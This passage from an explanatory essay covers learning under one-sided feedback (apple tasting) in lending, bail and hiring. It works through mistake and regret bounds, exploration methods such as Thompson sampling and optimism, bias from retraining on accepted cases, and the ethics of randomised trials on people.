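If *b* is 4 and there are 10,000 cases, the lottery covers 2% of refusals, and the last two terms allow for 400 mistakes, or 4% of cases. With a million cases, the lottery covers 0.2% of refusals, and the two terms allow for 4,000 mistakes, or 0.4% of cases. The number of cases grows a hundredfold, but the allowance for mistakes grows only tenfold. A 5% lottery could waste up to 50,000 trials on a million cases.

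### Why the mistakes keep growing

No learner can do much better than this in general. Suppose 10,000 proposals arrive in 100 batches of 100 identical ones, and at most one batch is good. A learner who saw every answer could refuse everything until a refusal turned out to be wrong, and would make at most one mistake.

With one-sided feedback, the learner can find out whether a batch is good only by launching something from it. If a learner that has found nothing good so far has at least a 50% chance of testing each of the 100 batches, it makes at least 50 wrong launches on average when all the batches are bad. If the chance is below 50% for some batch, an opponent can make that batch the good one. The learner then misses all 100 proposals in it more than half the time, which is more than 50 mistakes on average. So every learner can be forced to make about 50 mistakes on average, which is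 half the square root of 10,000.

This argument requires a supply of new kinds of case that grows with *T*, each of which could be the first good one. Raman and colleagues prove that this requirement separates hard problems from easy ones. If the length of such a run of cases is limited, the learner can accept a case whenever any rule not yet eliminated classifies it as good. It then never refuses a good case, and every bad case it accepts eliminates at least one rule. With 20 possible rules, it makes at most 19 mistakes, however many cases arrive. Learning is also easy if every kind of case is good except one, because the learner can accept everything until its first mistake, which shows it which kind to avoid.

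If there is no such limit, the number of mistakes grows as √*T* when the rules would be learnable with full feedback, and in proportion to *T* when they wouldn't be. Raman and colleagues show that no other growth rates are possible in this version of the problem.

Real proposals seldom follow any rule perfectly, so the aim is to keep regret low, meaning the number of extra mistakes compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Raman and colleagues' algorithm for this case, EXP4.AT, gives each of several advisers a weight. It launches with a probability close to the weighted share who say "go", but never below a small minimum. After each launch, it cuts the weights of the advisers who were wrong. It cuts them more if the launch was unlikely, because that result also represents many similar proposals the algorithm refused.

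With *N* advisers, its expected regret is at most 3√(*T* ln *N*). For ten advisers and 10,000 proposals, this bound is 455 more mistakes than the best adviser would make, and the minimum launch probability is about 1%. A firm can include an imaginary adviser who always says "go", which also tests whether it should ignore the real ones. Even a learner who sees every outcome has regret of order √*T* on noisy data, so one-sided feedback adds relatively little regret here. It matters much more when a perfect rule exists, because the number of mistakes can then keep growing instead of staying fixed.

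### Fixed schedules, chosen orders and abstentions

A bank or a court may be unable to decide cases at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that learning is possible without randomness. When a perfect rule exists, the paper's algorithm tracks how many of the cases the learner refused would have been accepted by each rule still in contention. Each such case increases the rule's weight, and the learner accepts a new case when the rules that would accept it have enough combined weight.

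This raises the guaranteed limit on mistakes by only a factor of about √(log *T*). With noisy data, avoiding randomness can do much more harm, because an opponent who can predict the learner's choices can put the good cases where the learner will refuse them. If the best rule makes about √*T* mistakes, a learner that randomizes can also keep its mistakes near √*T*, but one that doesn't can be forced to make about *T*^(3/4). In a million cases, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 32,000 mistakes instead of 1,000.

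A learner may do better if it can see all the cases in advance and choose their order. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* gives the example of a company that reads all its applications before deciding whom to interview. Suppose a lender knows that everyone above some credit score will repay and everyone below it will default, but doesn't know the score. If an opponent chooses the order, the lender may keep making mistakes indefinitely, because the opponent can always pick another applicant whose score is in the uncertain range. A lender who chooses the order can start with the highest score and work down. The first default shows where to stop, so the lender makes only one mistake.

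The paper proves that when a perfect rule exists and the learner chooses the order of the cases, the number of mistakes has four possible growth rates. It can stay fixed, grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases, grow roughly as the square root of that number, or grow in proportion to it. Choosing the order doesn't help much with the 100 batches, because the learner still has to test each one. With noisy data, the best achievable regret again grows roughly as the square root of the number of cases, unless the rules are unlearnable.

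Some learners can also abstain, for example by passing a case to a human reviewer. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a learner that faces a mix of ordinary cases and cases planted by an opponent. It can abstain from planted cases without penalty, but abstaining from an ordinary case counts as an error. In one version, the learner sees the answer only if it predicts, so abstaining plays the role of the safe action.

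Yu and Blanchard prove that over *T* cases, for any α between 0 and 1, an opponent can force either *T*^α/32 wrong predictions or *T*^(1 − α)/2 needless abstentions on average. With 10,000 cases, that means about 3 wrong predictions or 50 needless abstentions when α is 1/2, and about 0.3 or 500 when α is 1/4. A learner that must almost never be wrong may therefore have to abstain on many cases it could have decided. Their algorithm can keep both kinds of error to roughly *T*^(3/4), and hiding the answers after abstentions barely weakens this guarantee. The result assumes that one rule of a suitable type labels every case correctly.

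### Exploring where there is most to learn

A simple lottery tests all stopped proposals equally often, including kinds the firm has already tried a hundred times. Under optimism, also known as the upper confidence bound method, the firm instead adds a bonus to the estimated success rate for each kind of proposal and launches if the total is high enough. The bonus is larger when there is less evidence. Under Thompson sampling, the firm draws a success rate at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that rate were true. It therefore launches rarely when it is nearly sure that a kind of proposal is bad, and more often when it is uncertain.

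The table applies both methods to kinds of proposal that have succeeded half the time so far. A launch is still worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 67%. For Thompson sampling, the firm initially treats all success rates as equally likely.

| Results so far | Upper end of 95% interval | Optimism | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 4 | 99% | Launch | Launches 21% of the time |
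| 10 successes in 20 | 72% | Launch | Launches 6% of the time |
| 20 successes in 40 | 65% | Refuse | Launches 1% of the time |
| 50 successes in 100 | 60% | Refuse | Launches less than 0.1% of the time |

An optimistic rule with a fixed 95% interval can still lead to rejecting a good kind of proposal forever after some unlucky outcomes. Versions with long-run guarantees avoid this by slowly widening the interval as decisions accumulate.

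In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) analysed Thompson sampling for cases with *d* recorded features and noisy outcomes. They proved that its regret, averaged over the learner's starting beliefs, grows no faster than √(*dT* log *T*). An earlier regret bound for an optimistic algorithm is about *d*^(3/2) times larger, or about 1,000 times larger with 100 features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the optimistic algorithm, because its bound holds for every possible truth, not just on average. But Thompson sampling also did better in their simulations, and they note that optimistic methods often become competitive only after a very large number of cases.

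Thompson sampling has a practical weakness because the learner usually has to approximate its beliefs. Grant and Leslie mention a result showing that, in some related problems, a small but persistent error in this approximation can make regret grow in proportion to *T*.

Optimistic methods need a margin of error, which complex models often can't provide. In lending (sometimes called the bank loan problem), a *pseudo-label* can replace the margin of error. The lender adds a new applicant to the training data as if they had repaid, retrains the model, and lends if the new model predicts repayment. An applicant unlike anyone on file will probably get a loan, because the invented repayment is the only evidence about such people. One who closely resembles 50 defaulters probably won't, because one invented repayment can't outweigh 50 real defaults. If the lender grants the loan, the real result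 replaces the invented one.

### Retraining on one's own acceptances

Many organisations retrain a model on the latest results and accept every case that scores above a fixed threshold. This can correct only the mistakes that lead to acceptances, although the organisations may expect it to correct the model's other mistakes over time as well.

Suppose a lender needs a repayment rate of two-thirds to break even, and its first model refuses everyone under 25, although 80% of them would repay. Two new models differ only in whether they accept applicants under 25. They do equally well on the lender's records, which contain no borrowers that young. If the lender happens to choose the model that refuses young applicants, the next year's records won't contain any young borrowers either.

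Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove this more generally. If the first rule excludes a group that is worth accepting, a threshold rule can be the best possible rule for the recorded cases but not for the whole population.

They propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance and training the decision rule directly to maximise benefit, with each result weighted according to how likely the acceptance was. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, this improved both the decision-maker's returns and fairness between groups. However, they assume that the record contains everything relevant that influenced earlier decisions.

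Retraining can also make a model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give an example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restated here in terms of loans. Nine in ten applicants live in rural areas and one in ten lives in a city, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which can't be negative. Raising this number increases the predicted chance of repayment for city applicants and lowers that chance by the same amount for rural applicants. At zero, everyone has a predicted chance of 50%, which is just enough to get a loan.

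With complete data, the best setting is zero, and everyone gets a loan. But if the lender starts anywhere above zero, it lends only to city applicants. They all repay, so retraining raises the setting to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the model gives country applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying. The model is deliberately too simple to predict that both groups will repay, but the example shows that a lender's model can get worse even when every loan is repaid.

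The paper is mainly about applicants who change in response to the rule, for instance because repaying a loan improves their credit score. If a lender could see every outcome, and applicants didn't react too strongly, repeated retraining would lead to a stable rule, one that is still the best choice after applicants have reacted to it. This is no longer guaranteed when the lender retrains only on accepted applicants.

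Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst plausible outcomes for refused applicants. They assume the chance of repayment changes only gradually as an applicant's features change. Suppose it changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between applicants. If accepted applicants of one kind repay half the time, applicants two units away repay between 20% and 80% of the time. Accepting a new kind of applicant can narrow these ranges.

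Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants. It came closer to the stable rule than retraining on accepted applicants alone, and by the end the average range for refused applicants was only about 8 points wide. A doubly robust method failed badly, perhaps because a fixed threshold leaves some applicants with no chance of acceptance. But the main tests assumed that the lender knew how gradually repayment changes, which it can't learn from its accepted applicants. In a further test, they estimated this from a small group accepted at random, so even a method designed for fixed thresholds may depend on some random acceptance.

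### Hiring as exploration

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied optimism to choosing applicants for interview, using data on recruitment for professional services jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared the company's own choices with those of two algorithms. A conventional algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm added a bonus to each applicant's predicted chance, equal to 1.96 times a measure of the prediction's uncertainty.

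Li and colleagues found that both algorithms chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company had interviewed. The conventional algorithm selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, while the exploring one increased demographic diversity. Li told MIT Sloan that the exploring algorithm would have interviewed twice as many under-represented minorities and more than doubled the predicted share of interviews that led to a hire, although it gave no weight to diversity.

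This happened because applicants from groups the company had rarely interviewed tended to get a larger bonus. But exploration doesn't favour every under-represented group. It did less for women, because the men in the data varied more in geography, education and race and so received larger bonuses on average. A company that wants to interview more women would need to pursue that aim separately.

The results are predictions, because nobody can observe how applicants the company never interviewed would have done. They also measure success by whether the company hired someone, not by how well that person did the job. If interviewers are biased, an algorithm that learns from their decisions will learn the bias too. Hiring is still a good setting for exploration, because an unsuccessful interview wastes a few hours, whereas a mistaken loan or release can do lasting harm.

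### Learning from data that past results have shaped

A learner who explores more after good results gets a biased record, like the learners who quit after one bad result. If the firm knows how likely it was to run each trial, it can remove this bias with the inverse-probability weighting described earlier. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) uses this weighting to keep an algorithm's estimates correct on average while the algorithm chooses what to observe.

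The option in the earlier example yields +1 or −1 with equal probability. A learner who gets +1 always tries again, but one who gets −1 now has a 20% chance of trying again instead of always quitting. The weighted estimate therefore multiplies a second result that follows −1 by five and counts a missing one as zero. It then averages the first and second results.

| First result | Second result | Share of learners | Simple average | Weighted estimate |
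|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 25% | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | none | 40% | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | 0 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | 5% | −1 | −3 |
| Average of all learners | | | −0.2 | 0 |

The weighted estimates correctly average zero, but some, such as +2 and −3, are impossible values for the option. Weighting removes the bias but adds noise. Alon and colleagues' algorithm limits the noise by setting a minimum rate of exploration, so that no single result counts too heavily.

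A firm that runs a lottery sets each case's chance of selection itself. Unlike a lender that weights results from old files, it doesn't have to estimate these probabilities, and unrecorded impressions can't affect who is selected. It only has to record each probability when it makes the decision. Thompson sampling provides probabilities that the firm can calculate and record, but optimism and fixed thresholds give some cases no chance of selection, so no weighting can make the results represent them. Ordinary margins of error may also be wrong when earlier results determined which cases the firm tried.

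### Is it acceptable to experiment on people?

A lottery for loans or bail puts people at risk partly for the benefit of others. Borrowers at least asked for a loan, and the lender bears much of the loss from a default. But a default can hurt the borrower too, and most of the people to whom Monedo lent at random defaulted. Bail raises a harder problem, because a released defendant may harm someone who never agreed to take part. If the judge thought the defendant dangerous, the court's need for better data would be hard to defend to a victim as a reason for the release.

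A court that never experiments may go on jailing people needlessly, and it can't tell from its records how many. This is a good reason to look for evidence, but it doesn't settle who should bear the risk of producing it. The case for releasing some people by lottery is weakest when the lottery is too small to change any decision, or when the court wouldn't act on the results. It is also weaker if the court already assigns cases as if at random to judges who differ in leniency, because their decisions provide some of the evidence without any judge having to release someone against their own judgement.

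Limiting the experiment can reduce the harm. A lender can offer refused applicants small loans and cap its total losses, and a court can exclude defendants charged with violent crimes. But these limits also restrict what the experiment can show, because people who repay a small loan might default on a large one, and the court would learn nothing about the defendants it excluded.

Another way is to concentrate the trials on borderline cases. Suppose 100 of the 400 stopped proposals are borderline and would succeed 60% of the time, while the other 300 would succeed a third of the time. On average, a trial loses 0.2 units if the proposal is borderline and 1 unit if it isn't. The table compares two ways of making 20 trials.

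| | Borderline trials | Other trials | Expected loss | Standard error of overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 5 | 15 | 16 | 0.11 |
| Mostly borderline | 15 | 5 | 8 | 0.16 |

Concentrating on borderline cases halves the loss but makes the overall estimate less precise. Testing only borderline cases would reduce the loss to 4 and show whether the firm should move its threshold slightly. But it would never reveal a good group the adviser has wrongly placed far below the threshold, such as the young applicants in the lending example. So it is worth keeping a small chance of a trial for clear refusals where the possible harm is tolerable.

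Sometimes a decision-maker can learn about a case without taking the risky action. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) studies hiring in stages, where an employer reads every application, then spends more on phone calls and visits for selected applicants. In simulations with data from a large US graduate programme in computer science, its algorithms chose better candidates or spent less than the existing process. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues) considers a learner who gets feedback only when it abstains, for instance because abstaining triggers a more expensive check, so the cautious action is the one that produces information. Random biopsies of men with negative screening tests work in a similar way, and supply the data that the Begg and Greenes correction needs.

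A firm that relied entirely on paid checks would learn more slowly. Alon and colleagues show that when only a separate, costly action reveals the outcomes of the others, the best achievable regret grows as about *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret over a million cases would be 10,000 instead of 1,000. Launches provide information more cheaply because many are worth making anyway.

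In the example, an accurate check is better than a random trial if it costs less than 0.8 units. A second adviser's opinion would probably cost less, but that adviser might share the first one's blind spots. The firm can compare a check with real results only for proposals it launches, so it would still need to try a few of the "stops" to find out whether the check works on them.
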